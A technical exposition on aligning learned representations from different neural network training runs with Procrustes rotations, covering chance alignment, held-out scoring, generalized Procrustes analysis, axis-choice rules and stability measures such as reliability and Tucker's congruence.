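The points are rotated about the origin, so the result depends on where the origin is. If the analyst also allows a shift, the best shift for any rotation moves the mean of the rotated run onto the mean of the reference run. This is equivalent to centering each column of both tables at zero before computing $M$.

Centering matters a lot for ReLU features, because nonnegative numbers have positive means. Suppose the mean vector accounts for 80% of the sum of squares in each table. A rotation that only aligns the two mean vectors then gives a cosine of about 0.8 between the tables, even if the images vary around those means in unrelated ways. Correlations across images don't depend on the means, so they would show that the variation is unrelated, but the rotation would still be fitted mostly to the means.

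Centering cannot replace the rotation. Maystre and colleagues give an example with two points near (1, 0) in one run and two near (0, 1) in the other. After centering, the first run's points differ only along the second axis and the other run's only along the first, so the runs are still perpendicular and aligning them requires swapping the axes. Centering also changes dot products, which matters if a search system uses them.

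Multiplying $B$ by a positive constant multiplies $M$ by the same constant and leaves $R$ unchanged, so an analyst can fit an overall scale after the rotation. For centered tables, the best scale is $\sum_i s_i / \|B\|_F^2$. *An Annotation-Free Pipeline for 3D Auricular Bowl Atlas Construction* uses this formula to align scans of ears.

Standardizing divides each column by its own standard deviation, which keeps factors with large variances from dominating the fit but can destroy an exact rotation. In the worked example, run A's columns are uncorrelated, while run B's correlate at 0.58. Standardizing doesn't change those correlations, and once all the variances are equal, no rotation can turn one table into the other. The best rotation then gives column correlations of 0.998 and 0.994, with a nonzero error.

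Standardizing makes sense when the scale of each factor is arbitrary or when the analyst wants every factor to count equally. It makes less sense when the argument for allowing rotations depends on distances in the original features. When a factor is almost always zero, dividing by its tiny standard deviation gives the few nonzero values enormous weight. A factor that never varies has a standard deviation of zero, so it should be left at zero or dropped from the comparison.

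### Reflections and ties

The matrix $UV^\top$ can be a reflection. Jasa and colleagues note that orthogonal matrices have determinant 1 or −1, and only those with determinant 1 are strictly rotations. Alignment methods for physical objects usually allow only rotations, since a reflection would turn a left ear into a right one. *The quaternion-based spatial-coordinate and orientation-frame alignment problems* gives the rotation-only solution for any number of dimensions. The solution inserts a diagonal matrix between $U$ and $V^\top$ that is the identity, except that one entry may be −1. Placing the −1 at the smallest singular value, $s_d$, raises the squared error by $4s_d$, the smallest possible increase.

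Allowing only strict rotations can badly understate the similarity between two runs' latent factors. Suppose two runs have the same two uncorrelated factors with equal variance, but in the opposite order. Swapping two columns is a reflection, so a full Procrustes fit aligns the runs perfectly. Every strict rotation gives $\mathrm{tr}(R^\top M) = 0$, so a method limited to rotations would give a similarity of zero. With 512 factors the loss is usually small, because it involves only the weakest pair of directions. Still, anyone who borrows a routine from chemistry or computer vision should check whether it forbids reflections.

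When $M$ is invertible, the best $R$ is unique, even if some singular values are equal. When some singular values are zero, the data do not determine how to pair the corresponding directions. In Schönemann's example of four points on a line, the fit determines where the horizontal axis goes, but the vertical axis can point in either perpendicular direction, so a reflection fits the targets as well as the 45-degree turn does.

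Zero singular values arise when a factor never varies, when some direction in one run is uncorrelated with everything in the other, or when there are too few inputs. Centered tables with $n$ rows give a matrix $M$ of rank at most $n - 1$, so 300 inputs leave at least 213 of 512 directions undetermined. The tied solutions have the same error on the inputs used for fitting but rotate new inputs differently, and software returns one of them without warning. In real data, noise usually makes the singular values small rather than exactly zero. The solution is then technically unique, but a slightly different sample would pair the weak directions differently.

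### How a rotation fits noise

A rotation in 512 dimensions has $512 \cdot 511/2 = 130{,}816$ adjustable parameters, so many that fitting them can produce agreement between two unrelated runs. The amount of agreement is easiest to calculate for white features, which are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1.

Suppose $A$ and $B$ are unrelated white tables and $n$ is much larger than $d$. Each entry of $M$ is a sum of $n$ products, one per input. The products have mean 0 and variance 1, so their sum is roughly normal with mean 0 and variance $n$. $M$ therefore behaves roughly like $\sqrt{n}\,G$, where $G$ is a $d \times d$ matrix with independent standard normal entries.

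For large $d$, the singular values of $G/\sqrt{d}$ follow a quarter-circle distribution between 0 and 2, with mean

$$\int_0^2 x\,\frac{\sqrt{4 - x^2}}{\pi}\,dx = \frac{8}{3\pi} \approx 0.85.$$

Bandeira and colleagues give the same limit for the average singular value. The average singular value of $M$ is therefore about $0.85\sqrt{nd}$. After the fit, the sum of products between matching columns is $s_1 + \dots + s_d$ over all columns together, so dividing by $n$ and $d$ gives the average covariance per column. The columns of a rotated white table still have variance close to 1, which makes this an average correlation too:

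$$\bar r_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{1}{nd}\sum_i s_i \approx 0.85\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Two unrelated tables with $d = 512$ factors and $n = 5{,}000$ inputs have an average correlation of about 0.27 after rotation. Their correlation before rotation would be close to zero, so comparing the two values would wrongly suggest that the rotation had recovered shared structure. Halving the chance level after rotation takes four times as many inputs, and it is still 0.09 with 50,000. The strongest pair of directions looks even more convincing. Its covariance is about $2\sqrt{d/n}$, or 0.64 for 5,000 inputs, because the quarter-circle distribution extends to 2.

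The approximation fails when $n$ is not much larger than $d$, and chance alignment then becomes stronger. A few random vectors in a high-dimensional space have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular. A rotation can take any such set almost exactly onto any other, so pure noise aligns almost perfectly when there are far fewer inputs than factors.

Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, derive a matching result for the distance that remains after the best rotation. They construct a case in which the ordinary estimate of the squared distance, divided by the number of factors, is off by $\frac{16}{3\pi}\sqrt{d/n}$ for suitably scaled features. This is twice the chance correlation above because the squared distance subtracts twice the sum of singular values. They also prove that the ordinary estimate cannot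 in general converge faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The inflation is greatest when the true similarity is low. Pospisil and colleagues used recordings from mouse visual cortex to compare groups of 40 neurons that had responded to different sets of 400 images. The responses were independent, so the correct similarity was zero, but the ordinary estimate was above zero. They found the same upward bias when they compared two ResNet-50 image classifiers using few images.

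The alternative estimator computes the sum of singular values from the moments of the covariance matrix. It has much less bias than the ordinary estimate when similarity is low, but it varies more from sample to sample. It did worse than the ordinary estimate on the mouse data when the correct similarity was 1.

Real features are rarely white. A few directions often carry most of the variance, and the rest contribute little to the fit, so the chance level depends on how many directions have substantial variance. Pospisil and colleagues confirm this for the ResNet-50 networks, where the bias depended on how quickly the variance fell across principal components. They warn that such differences can distort comparisons across a large collection of networks. One model may appear more stable than another only because its variance is spread over more directions, which gives the rotation more noise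 to fit.

An analyst can measure the chance level for a pair of runs by shuffling the rows of one table and refitting the rotation. Shuffling whole rows keeps the variances and correlations within each run but destroys the correspondence between inputs. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) applies this idea to matching individual neurons between models. After the shuffle, the number of matched neurons fell to roughly 20 to 100 and no longer grew systematically with model size. The growth in the original comparison therefore depended on responses to the same inputs.

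### Scoring on inputs that the fit has not seen

Computing $R$ on a random part of the inputs and measuring agreement on the rest removes the inflation more directly. If the runs are unrelated, each column's expected correlation on the held-out inputs is zero, because $R$ contains no information about those inputs. With 5,000 held-out inputs, a single column's correlation would typically deviate from zero by about $1/\sqrt{5000} = 0.014$, and the average over hundreds of columns would deviate by much less.

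Held-out scores tend to be slightly too low because noise in the fitted rotation makes it slightly worse than the best rotation for the whole population of inputs. An in-sample score tends to be too high because it is computed on the same inputs used to fit the rotation. Reporting both gives a rough range, and a large gap between them suggests that the fit needs more inputs.

Every quantity estimated from the data, including the column means, the scales and any principal components, has to come from the fitting inputs alone. Related inputs should also stay on the same side of the split. For a language model, neighboring tokens from one document have similar features, so scattering them across both parts means fitting the rotation on close copies of the test inputs.

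### The ResNet-18 study

Li and Ni used a held-out fit to obtain the CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 reliabilities from the first section. They trained in the usual way, with standard data augmentation and stochastic gradient descent with momentum (learning rate 0.1, weight decay 0.0005). Because the images are small, they used a 3×3 filter in the first layer and removed the max-pooling step that usually follows.

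They standardized each column across images, fitted the rotation on a random half of the test images and scored it on the other half by the average column-by-column correlation, which is the per-dimension reliability. The table also includes two measures that do not depend on the choice of axes. One is the correlation of distances between pairs of images. The other is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of features have the same geometry up to rotation and overall scale.

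| Measure | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-dimension reliability, no alignment | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Per-dimension reliability, held-out rotation | 0.813 | 0.902 |
| Correlation of distances between images | 0.823 | not computed |
| Linear CKA | 0.852 | 0.924 |

Chance cannot explain the aligned values. Each fit used about 5,000 of the 10,000 images in a CIFAR test set, which is the case that gave an in-sample chance level of 0.27 for white features. On held-out images the chance level is close to zero. The distances and CKA, which involve no fitted rotation, also show strong agreement. The numbers in the table are on different scales, so the small gap between 0.813 and 0.823 does not support a comparison.

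Two further tests varied choices that should not affect the CIFAR-100 reliability. Using a different seed as the reference kept it between 0.812 and 0.814, and fitting the rotation on anything from 25% to 75% of the test images kept it between 0.807 and 0.817. If the rotation had been fitted on too few images, the reliability should have risen noticeably as the share tripled. Both tests reuse the same three networks, so they provide less evidence about how much the result would change with new ones.

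A reliability of 0.813 means that, on average, a rotated column of one run predicts at least 66% of the variance of its counterpart in another run. The average does not show how the agreement is distributed. It would also be 0.813 if 416 of the 512 columns matched perfectly and the other 96 did not match at all. Jasa and colleagues point out that the Frobenius norm also cannot distinguish a few badly aligned directions from moderate errors in all of them.

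They also study two other norms. The spectral norm depends only on the direction with the largest error, and a robust norm is less affected by a few inputs that fit badly. Neither gives a formula for the rotation like $UV^\top$, but in several of their simulations the ordinary Procrustes rotation was a good substitute for the solutions that take more computation. For factors, it is simpler to publish the whole distribution of column correlations.

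It is less clear how much of the change from 0.003 to 0.813 required a rotation. The freedom to rotate is only approximate here, because the final ReLU keeps every feature nonnegative, and most rotations would make some features negative.

A layer's units can still be reordered without changing what the network computes, provided their outgoing weights are reordered with them, as *Convergent Learning* (2015) notes. If unrelated columns have correlations near zero, a random reordering is enough to reduce the raw reliability to almost nothing. Li and Ni compare only the raw and the rotated features. Fitting the best permutation on the same half of the images would show how much of the gain comes from reordering. Nelson and colleagues' results for two other ResNet-18 networks suggest that reordering alone would fall well short of the full gain, since a rotation removed almost half of the error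 that the best permutation left.

Part of the agreement probably comes from the class labels. Accurate classifiers tend to place images of the same class close together, and two networks that both do this have similar layouts even if they share little else. An analyst could subtract each class's mean from its images in both runs and refit the rotation. High reliability would then show that the runs also arrange images similarly within each class. Li and Ni do not report this test.

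### When similar dot products guarantee a good rotation

The ResNet-18 networks agree on distances between images, and a rotation aligns them well. The two findings are connected. If two runs had exactly the same dot products between all pairs of inputs, one would be an exact rotation of the other. Maystre and colleagues prove an approximate version. In the notation of this section, $AA^\top$ contains the dot products between all pairs of inputs in run A, and their theorem states that

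$$\|AA^\top - BB^\top\|_F \le \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \min_R \|BR - A\|_F \le (2d)^{1/4}\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

The proof replaces each run with the square root of its matrix of dot products, which is a rotated copy of the original table padded with columns of zeros. A known inequality for matrix square roots then bounds the difference between the two roots in terms of $\varepsilon$, but the inequality uses the fourth powers of the difference's singular values. Converting this to the Frobenius norm introduces a factor that depends on the rank of the difference. That rank is at most $2d$ because each root has rank at most $d$, which explains the $2d$ in the bound. The last step shows that the best rotation of $B$ onto $A$ leaves no more error than the difference between the two roots.

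No general bound of this form can be smaller. For example, one factor might have values 1 and 1 on two inputs in run A, and 1 and −1 in run B. An orthogonal transformation can only keep a single factor or flip its sign, and either choice leaves one input wrong by 2. The dot product between the two inputs is 1 in run A and −1 in run B, so $\varepsilon = 2\sqrt{2}$ and the bound is exactly 2.

Earlier bounds divide $\varepsilon$ by the smallest singular value of one of the tables, so they become useless when some direction has almost no variance. The new bound has no such term and does not require centered data.

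The version for averages in the previous section limits the mean squared distance between matching vectors to $\sqrt{2d}\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is the typical difference between corresponding dot products. A small $\delta$ does not necessarily mean that two runs agree. Suppose the runs consist of unrelated unit vectors spread evenly in all directions. Their dot products are all close to zero and differ between the runs by about $\sqrt{2/d}$. Substituting this for $\delta$ gives a bound of 2 for every $d$, which is the average squared distance between unrelated unit vectors. With 512 factors, $\sqrt{2/d}$ is 0.0625, so two runs whose dot products differ by only 0.06 may not agree at all, and the bound is informative only when $\delta$ is well below that.

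In practice, rotations often align embeddings much more closely than the bound guarantees. Maystre and colleagues compared all 21 pairs of seven text embedding models, which had between 312 and 1,024 factors. The distances after rotation were far below the bound, though they grew with the difference in dot products roughly as expected from the theory. They also tested the rotations in search, embedding queries with one model and documents with another. The search failed almost completely until they aligned the models with a rotation fitted on a sample of documents. The gains from larger samples leveled off at roughly 10,000 documents.

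## Combining many runs and choosing the axes

With three or more runs, an analyst can align every run with either one reference run or the average of all runs. Using a reference run requires only the two-run formula, which gives the best rotation of each remaining run onto the reference. Li and Ni did this with their three ResNet-18 networks, and changing the reference hardly affected the result.

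The drawback of using one run as the reference is that anything peculiar to its seed affects every comparison. Suppose each run is a rotated copy of one shared table plus its own noise, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of the shared part. After a perfect alignment, a column correlates at 0.80 with the same column of the reference, but at 0.89 with the average of 19 other runs, because averaging cancels most of their noise. A less noisy target also makes the fitted rotation more accurate.

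A third option is to fit a separate rotation for every pair of runs, but 20 runs would need 190 rotations. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues, 2026) points out that these rotations may also be inconsistent. Rotating run A onto run B and then the result onto run C generally gives a different table from rotating A directly onto C. If each run instead has one rotation into a shared space, going from A to C directly or through B gives the same table.

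### Rotating every run to a shared average

Generalized Procrustes analysis looks for one rotation per run and one shared table that together give the smallest total error. For $K$ runs with representation matrices $Z_1, \dots, Z_K$, it minimizes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \|Z_k R_k - \bar Z\|_F^2$$

over the orthogonal matrices $R_1, \dots, R_K$ and the shared table $\bar Z$. If the rotations are fixed, the best $\bar Z$ is the mean of the rotated runs. If $\bar Z$ is fixed, each rotation is an ordinary two-run problem. The algorithm alternates between the two:

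1. Center the columns of every table. If the overall sizes are arbitrary, also divide each table by its Frobenius norm.
2. Choose a starting target, such as one of the runs.
3. Rotate every run onto the target with the two-run formula.
4. Replace the target with the mean of the rotated runs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the error stops falling.

Neither step 3 nor step 4 can increase the error, but the loop may stop at a solution that is not the best one. As Sankaran notes, the problem has no closed-form solution. Substituting the mean for $\bar Z$ shows why:

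$$\sum_{k} \|Z_k R_k - \bar Z\|_F^2 = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j<k} \|Z_j R_j - Z_k R_k\|_F^2.$$

The loop is therefore minimizing the disagreement over all pairs of runs. Each pair has its own best rotation, but $K$ rotations usually cannot give every pair its best fit at once. Ling (2021), in *Near-Optimal Bounds for Generalized Orthogonal Procrustes Problem via Generalized Power Method*, notes that finding the best solution is NP-hard in general, even with only one factor, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

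The starting point can change the result. Suppose two runs have one factor each, with values (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1) on three inputs. Each run can only stay as it is or flip its sign. If the loop starts from the mean of the two runs, (0, −0.5, 0.5), both runs have a positive dot product with the target, so neither flips and the loop stops immediately with a squared error of 3. If it starts from the first run, the second flips to (1, 0, −1) and the final squared error is 1.

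The first start fails because each run is part of its own target. Leaving each run out of its target avoids this, but then the analyst has to update the runs one at a time. If the analyst updates both runs in the example together, both keep flipping forever. Won (2018), in *Orthogonal Trace-Sum Maximization*, reports that a popular algorithm for generalized CCA and Procrustes analysis can oscillate, and proposes a modified version that reliably converges. Won also gives a test that can certify that a solution is the best possible.

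Ling computes a starting point from all the runs by placing their tables side by side, taking the $d$ leading singular vectors, and replacing each run's block of these vectors with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Ling proves that the loop then reaches the best solution if the runs are rotated copies of one table plus sufficiently weak Gaussian noise. Simulations suggest that the tolerable noise is roughly proportional to $1/(\sqrt{d} + \sqrt{n/K})$ for $n$ inputs, so adding runs helps, but by less each time. The differences between real training runs are not independent Gaussian noise, so it is still worth trying several starting points and keeping the solution with the smallest error.

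### The rotation that alignment leaves free

Even the best solution does not determine the shared axes. As with two runs, turning everything by the same orthogonal matrix $Q$ leaves the error unchanged, since $\|Z_k R_k Q - \bar Z Q\|_F = \|Z_k R_k - \bar Z\|_F$. The rotations $R_kQ$ and the mean $\bar ZQ$ therefore fit exactly as well as $R_k$ and $\bar Z$. To translate factors from run $j$ to run $k$, one rotates into the shared space and out again, and $Q$ cancels:

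$$(R_jQ)(R_kQ)^\top = R_j QQ^\top R_k^\top = R_j R_k^\top.$$

The alignment thus determines how the runs relate to each other, but not which axes to use for all of them. Column 7 is the same direction of the shared space in every aligned run, but that direction is a convention. A loop that starts from run A usually ends with axes close to A's. Aligning every run to a fixed reference has the same problem, because the axes then come from the reference's seed.

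The choice of axes also changes how stable the individual factors look. Suppose the shared space has two directions of equal variance, one carrying a signal $u$ that is identical in every run and the other carrying noise $w$ that is unrelated between runs. With axes along these directions, the first column correlates at 1 between runs and the second at 0. If the axes are at 45 degrees to them, the columns are $(u+w)/\sqrt2$ and $(u-w)/\sqrt2$, and both correlate at 0.5. The runs are the same in both cases, and so is the average correlation of 0.5.

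### The same problem in Bayesian factor models

Even a single Bayesian factor analysis usually produces thousands of sets of loadings, drawn from the posterior, the distribution of loadings that are plausible given the data. If neither the data nor the prior favors any orientation, these draws can differ by arbitrary rotations. Averaging them directly is meaningless because loadings that point in opposite directions cancel out.

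The traditional remedy is to force some loadings to be zero. The first variable is allowed to depend only on the first factor, the second only on the first two, and so on, and each variable's loading on the factor it introduces must be positive. This fixes the axes, but it gives the first few variables a special role. If the first variable depends only weakly on all the factors, its direction is poorly determined, and a small change in its loadings turns every axis.

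In *The Directional Identification Problem in Bayesian Factor Analysis*, Aßmann, Boysen-Hogrefe and Pape (2012) show that the order of the variables can change the shape of the posterior. They used simulated data with ten variables and two factors, so there are 90 ways to choose the first two variables in order. They tried three orderings of the same data. One gave a well-behaved posterior, another a distorted one, and the third a distorted one with several peaks.

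Their alternative is to let the sampler rotate freely and then align the draws by applying the loop described above to the tables of loadings. They start from the last draw and usually need only five rounds. The result no longer depends on the order of the variables, but they note that one common rotation remains free and the starting draw determines the orientation. Anyone who wants interpretable factors can rotate the aligned draws afterward.

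The method also requires that the sampler has converged. Aßmann and colleagues check this with $\Lambda\Lambda^\top$, the loading matrix times its transpose, because rotations do not change it.

### Rules for choosing the axes

After aligning the runs, an analyst can choose one rotation $Q$ for the shared average and apply it to every run. If each run gets its own $Q$, the runs no longer share a coordinate system. The fit alone does not determine $Q$, so the analyst needs another rule for choosing it, and each rule depends on an assumption.

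| Rule | What it assumes | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Order by variance: use the principal components of the average | Directions with more variance matter more | Two directions have nearly equal variance |
| Varimax: make each factor's loadings either large or close to zero | Each variable depends on one or a few factors | Most variables depend on many factors |
| Sparsity: penalize or limit the nonzero weights | Each factor involves only a few variables | The result changes with the strength of the penalty |
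| Outside variable: point the first axis in the direction that best predicts it | The variable is relevant and its relation to the factors is linear | The prediction is weak, and the other axes remain free in any case |
| Fixed zeros: let chosen variables depend only on chosen factors | Those variables are suitable anchors | An anchor depends only weakly on the factors |

Varimax chooses the rotation that maximizes

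$$\sum_{l=1}^{d} \operatorname{Var}_j\!\big(\lambda_{jl}^2\big),$$

where $\lambda_{jl}$ is the loading of variable $j$ on factor $l$ after the rotation. The variance of the squared loadings is high when a factor has a few large loadings and many small ones.

Different rules can choose very different axes for the same space. Suppose a vocabulary test loads 0.8 on a verbal factor and 0.2 on a numerical one, and an arithmetic test loads 0.2 and 0.8 on the same factors. The squared loadings on each factor are 0.64 and 0.04, with a variance of 0.09, so the varimax total over both factors is 0.18. No other rotation gives a higher total, so varimax keeps these axes.

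Ordering by variance rotates the axes by 45 degrees instead. Both tests then load 0.71 on the first factor, and they load 0.42 and −0.42 on the second. The first factor explains as much of the tests' variance as possible, and it looks like general ability.

An analyst might instead want the first axis to predict school grades, which correlate at 0.6 with the verbal factor and 0.3 with the numerical one. The best direction is then 27 degrees from the verbal axis, which differs from both of the other solutions.

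A neural network has no test loadings for varimax to simplify, so the user must choose another matrix. Applying varimax to the output weights favors factors that each affect a few classes, while applying it to the average representation matrix favors factors that are large for a few inputs. If the factors have a Gaussian distribution with equal variances, the second option can't identify preferred axes, because every rotation gives the same expected value of the varimax criterion and noise determines the maximum.

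An axis chosen to predict an outside variable needs a held-out test, just as the rotation does, because a regression on 512 factors can find a direction that predicts almost any variable on the inputs used for fitting. This choice fixes only one axis, and the other 511 can still rotate freely among themselves.

### Results that do not depend on the axes

Some questions do not require a choice of axes. *Modeling Bipartite Dynamic Networks* (Luo, 2026) studies the exports of 190 countries across 143 industries linked to shipbuilding from 2012 to 2024. The model gives country $i$ a vector $u_i$ and industry $j$ a vector $v_j$ for each year. The country's expected exports in that industry depend on the dot product $u_i^\top v_j$, known characteristics, and how active each country and industry is overall. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the expected exports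 do not depend on the choice of axes.

Luo therefore bases statistical inference on the dot products. To measure uncertainty, Luo repeatedly simulates new data from the fitted model, refits the model, and computes the share of refits in which each dot product is positive. A share near 0 or 1 means the sign is stable.

The model applies the same Procrustes rotation to every year, so a two-dimensional plot can show how the countries move over time. Luo writes that the dimensions "have no substantive interpretation" and discusses only relative positions. For example, Japan gradually moves closer to South Korea, while France and China start close together and then move apart.

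Relying on the distances between countries requires a further assumption. Any invertible linear map of the country vectors would also leave the dot products unchanged if the industry vectors compensated for it, and such a map can change which countries are neighbors. Luo's model penalizes large country and industry vectors. This penalty, like weight decay on two successive layers, narrows the possible maps towards rotations, which preserve distances.

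The common rotation also leaves distances from the shared average unchanged. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, used these distances to find images on which vision models agree. They aligned four models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and measured how far each model's vector for an image was from the average vector. Vision and language models were also more similar on images with small distances, for some models up to twice as similar as on images with large distances.

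To check whether the distances reflect something about the images, they aligned three models and measured how far the fourth was from the average of the three. The distances among the three correlated with those of the fourth at 0.21 to 0.43, depending on which model they left out. This suggests a real but modest pattern. The padded tables had 1,536 columns, more than the number of images, so the rotations could fit a lot of noise and make the distances too small.

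### Aligning different models in one space

Achara and colleagues used generalized Procrustes analysis to build a shared space for models that differ in architecture, language or type of input. A shared space can help when two models are hard to align directly. For example, a direct rotation worked poorly between two image models trained on a version of CIFAR-100 in which outline drawings replaced 85% of the photographs. Translation between the two improved steadily as the researchers added models trained on ordinary photographs to the shared space. They measured translation by training a classifier on one model's features and applying it to the other's.

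An analyst can add a new model without repeating the whole alignment by keeping the shared average fixed and fitting one rotation for the new model. In image tests, this worked slightly better than fitting a separate rotation between the new model and each old one, but refitting the shared space with all the models worked better still.

However, a rotation was not the best choice for retrieval. The task was to find the translation of a sentence from a TED talk by comparing vectors from language models, each trained for one language. The table shows how often the nearest vector belonged to the correct translation.

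| Method | 3 languages | 5 languages | 10 languages | Worst pair among 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rotation for each pair | 57.1% | 47.1% | 43.0% | 23.0% |
| Generalized Procrustes analysis | 57.2% | 47.4% | 43.3% | 23.6% |
| Generalized CCA | 62.8% | 53.1% | 48.7% | 28.8% |
| Generalized Procrustes analysis with a correction | 63.7% | 55.3% | 50.3% | 31.4% |

Generalized Procrustes analysis was hardly more accurate than separate rotations, so its main advantage here is consistency. Generalized CCA did better because its linear maps can shrink directions on which the models differ. A rotation keeps those directions at full length, so they add noise to every comparison.

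The correction in the last row is a small neural network that all the models share. After the rotation, it moves each vector towards the average direction for the same sentence, with a penalty for moving too far. Achara and colleagues trained it on some sentences and tested it on others, so the improvement in retrieval does not come simply from fitting the test data. But unlike the rotation, the network does not preserve distances, and it is trained to increase agreement. High agreement after this step would therefore be poor evidence that the original models had learned the same geometry.

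Achara and colleagues grouped short user requests by their vectors and compared the groups with the true categories, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. The score was 0.198 both before and after generalized Procrustes analysis, because the clustering method uses only distances and a rotation does not change them. The correction raised the score to 0.300 by changing the distances.

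These models differed in much more than their seeds. For repeated runs of one model, the arguments for allowing only rotations are stronger, and the aim is usually to measure how much the runs disagree. A method that removes as much disagreement as possible would defeat that purpose.

### An early pipeline from training to selection

Sankaran's 2021 study combines these steps into a procedure for finding learned features that are both repeatable and useful for predicting an outcome:

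1. Split the data into one part for learning features and another for testing their relation to the outcome.
2. Draw 20 bootstrap samples from the first part, each by sampling with replacement, and train a model on each.
3. Compute the features of all the data under each model, and reduce each table to a few dimensions.
4. Align the 20 reduced tables with generalized Procrustes analysis.
5. For each aligned table, repeatedly fit a lasso regression to random halves of the data. Lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so the analyst can count how often it selects each feature.

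The second step changes the training data as well as any random choices in training, so the resulting instability combines both sources. Measuring how much comes from the seed alone would require training all 20 models on the same sample.

For the third step, Sankaran compares principal components with sparse components analysis, which limits the total size of the weights that define the components. The sparse components can be correlated, which probably explains why their selection frequencies varied more between runs. The later rotation can also mix the components, so an analyst who wants axes ordered by variance or sparsity should reapply the rule after the alignment.

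Sankaran first tested the procedure on 10,000 simulated images of tissue, where the true factors were known. Each image contained between 50 and 1,000 cells of three types. Other parameters controlled the sizes of the cells, how common each type was, and how the types clustered and mixed. The outcome, a made-up prognosis, was an exact weighted sum of these parameters, so a model that recovered them all could predict it perfectly.

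The experiment compared three ways of learning features:

- A convolutional network learned 512 features while predicting the outcome.
- A variational autoencoder learned 64 features from the images alone.
- A random-feature model used 1,048 small patches from the training images as filters and averaged each filter's response over the image, without any further training of the features.

Each method learned features from 15%, 50% or 90% of the data. Each combination of method and percentage had 20 bootstrap samples, for a total of 180 models. None of the methods learned a separate feature for each true parameter. Groups of features correlated with several parameters at once, and most features that were easy to relate to a parameter reflected the number of cells or the size of one cell type.

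In this experiment, the random features were the most stable after alignment, followed by the autoencoder's and then the convolutional network's. But the most stable features were not the most useful for prediction. Lasso selected the convolutional network's features most often, probably because that network had learned them by predicting the outcome.

Splitting the data evenly between learning features and selecting them gave the largest number of selected features. Features learned from 15% of the data were very unstable, while learning from 90% left too little data to select features reliably.

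Sankaran then applied the procedure to images from 41 patients with triple-negative breast cancer. Each pixel had one of seven labels for types of tumor and immune cells. Sankaran cut the images into patches and used the logarithm of the ratio of tumor cells to immune cells in each patch as the outcome. Patches from 32 patients were used to develop the models, and those from the other patients were kept for testing so that the test set did not contain near-copies of the training patches.

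Every combination of model and reduction method beat a simple baseline regression on the share of each pixel type, except random features with sparse components. The convolutional network's advantage in the simulation did not carry over. Its selection frequencies were similar to the autoencoder's, and lasso often selected random features across more dimensions than it did for either of the other models.

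The order of the aligned features did not match their usefulness. Lasso selected the convolutional network's fourth feature more often than its third, and the autoencoder's fifth more often than its third. These selection frequencies also depend on the choice of axes. If the outcome follows one direction in the shared space, lasso can select a single feature when an axis lies along that direction, but two axes at 45 degrees to it split the same information between two features.

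## Stability scores and what each one measures

A stability score summarizes how well the runs agree after alignment. The same runs can look stable on one score and unstable on another because the scores compare different things. The last column of the table shows whether rotating one run's factors, without realigning the runs afterward, changes the score.

| Score | What it compares | Range | More stable | Changes under rotation |
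|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-dimension reliability | One factor's values across inputs | −1 to 1 | Higher | Yes |
| Tucker's congruence | One factor's loadings | −1 to 1 | Higher | Yes |
| Matched cosine | One factor's direction vector | 0 to 1, ignoring sign | Higher | Yes |
| Recurrence share | One factor across many runs | 0 to 1 | Higher | Yes |
| Principal angles | The spaces that the factors span | 0° to 90° | Lower | No |
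| Linear CKA | The arrangement of the inputs | 0 to 1 | Higher | No |
| Subspace stability | Each run and the average run | 0 upward | Lower | No, since it includes its own alignment |
| Selection stability | Which factors predict an outcome | 0 to 1 | Higher | Yes |

### Reliability across inputs

For runs with $d$ columns, the per-dimension reliability from the ResNet-18 study is

$$\bar r(Z_A, Z_B) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \operatorname{corr}_i\big(Z_{A,ij},\, Z_{B,ij}\big).$$

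Li and Ni interpret each correlation with a simple model of measurement. A factor's value for one input is a target value, defined as the mean over all possible runs, plus noise that depends on the run. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the target across inputs and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. Two runs share only the target, so their covariance is $\tau^2$ and their correlation estimates

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

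This is the single-run reliability, the share of a factor's variance that would return in a new run. Averaging $K$ aligned runs divides the noise variance by $K$, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1 + (K-1)\rho_1}.$$

If a factor has a single-run reliability of 0.6, its average over five runs has a reliability of $3/3.4 = 0.88$. The 0.88 applies only to the averaged factor, so someone who plans to use one trained model should report 0.6.

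Reliability also matters when researchers relate a factor to an outcome, because noise weakens the observed correlation. Spearman's correction divides that correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which greatly inflates the result when an estimated reliability is close to zero. Li and Ni applied it to two measures of how hard training images are to learn and got correlations above 1 in magnitude in 70 of 100 image classes. They recommend correcting only if both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then using the upper confidence bounds of the reliabilities.

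### Tucker's congruence coefficient

Tucker's coefficient compares a factor's loadings, $x$ and $y$, in two analyses:

$$\phi(x, y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2 \,\sum_i y_i^2}}.$$

For the loadings (0.8, 0.7, 0.1, 0) and (0.7, 0.8, 0, 0.2), the sum of products is 1.12 and the sums of squares are 1.14 and 1.17, so the congruence is $1.12/\sqrt{1.14 \times 1.17} = 0.97$. A neural network has no test loadings, but an analyst can use the output weights instead. If the alignment replaces $Z_B$ with $Z_B R$, the corresponding weights are $W_B R$.

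The congruence formula is a Pearson correlation without subtracting the means. In the example, the Pearson correlation is 0.93, so the difference is small. The difference can be much larger when all the loadings are positive. For example, the loadings (0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6) have a congruence of 0.98 and a Pearson correlation of −1. Both factors affect all four variables about equally, and congruence mostly reflects this common level. MRC CBU's *How do I compare a pair of factor loadings?* notes that Barrett advises against the coefficient, although he concedes that it has probably given good results in the past.

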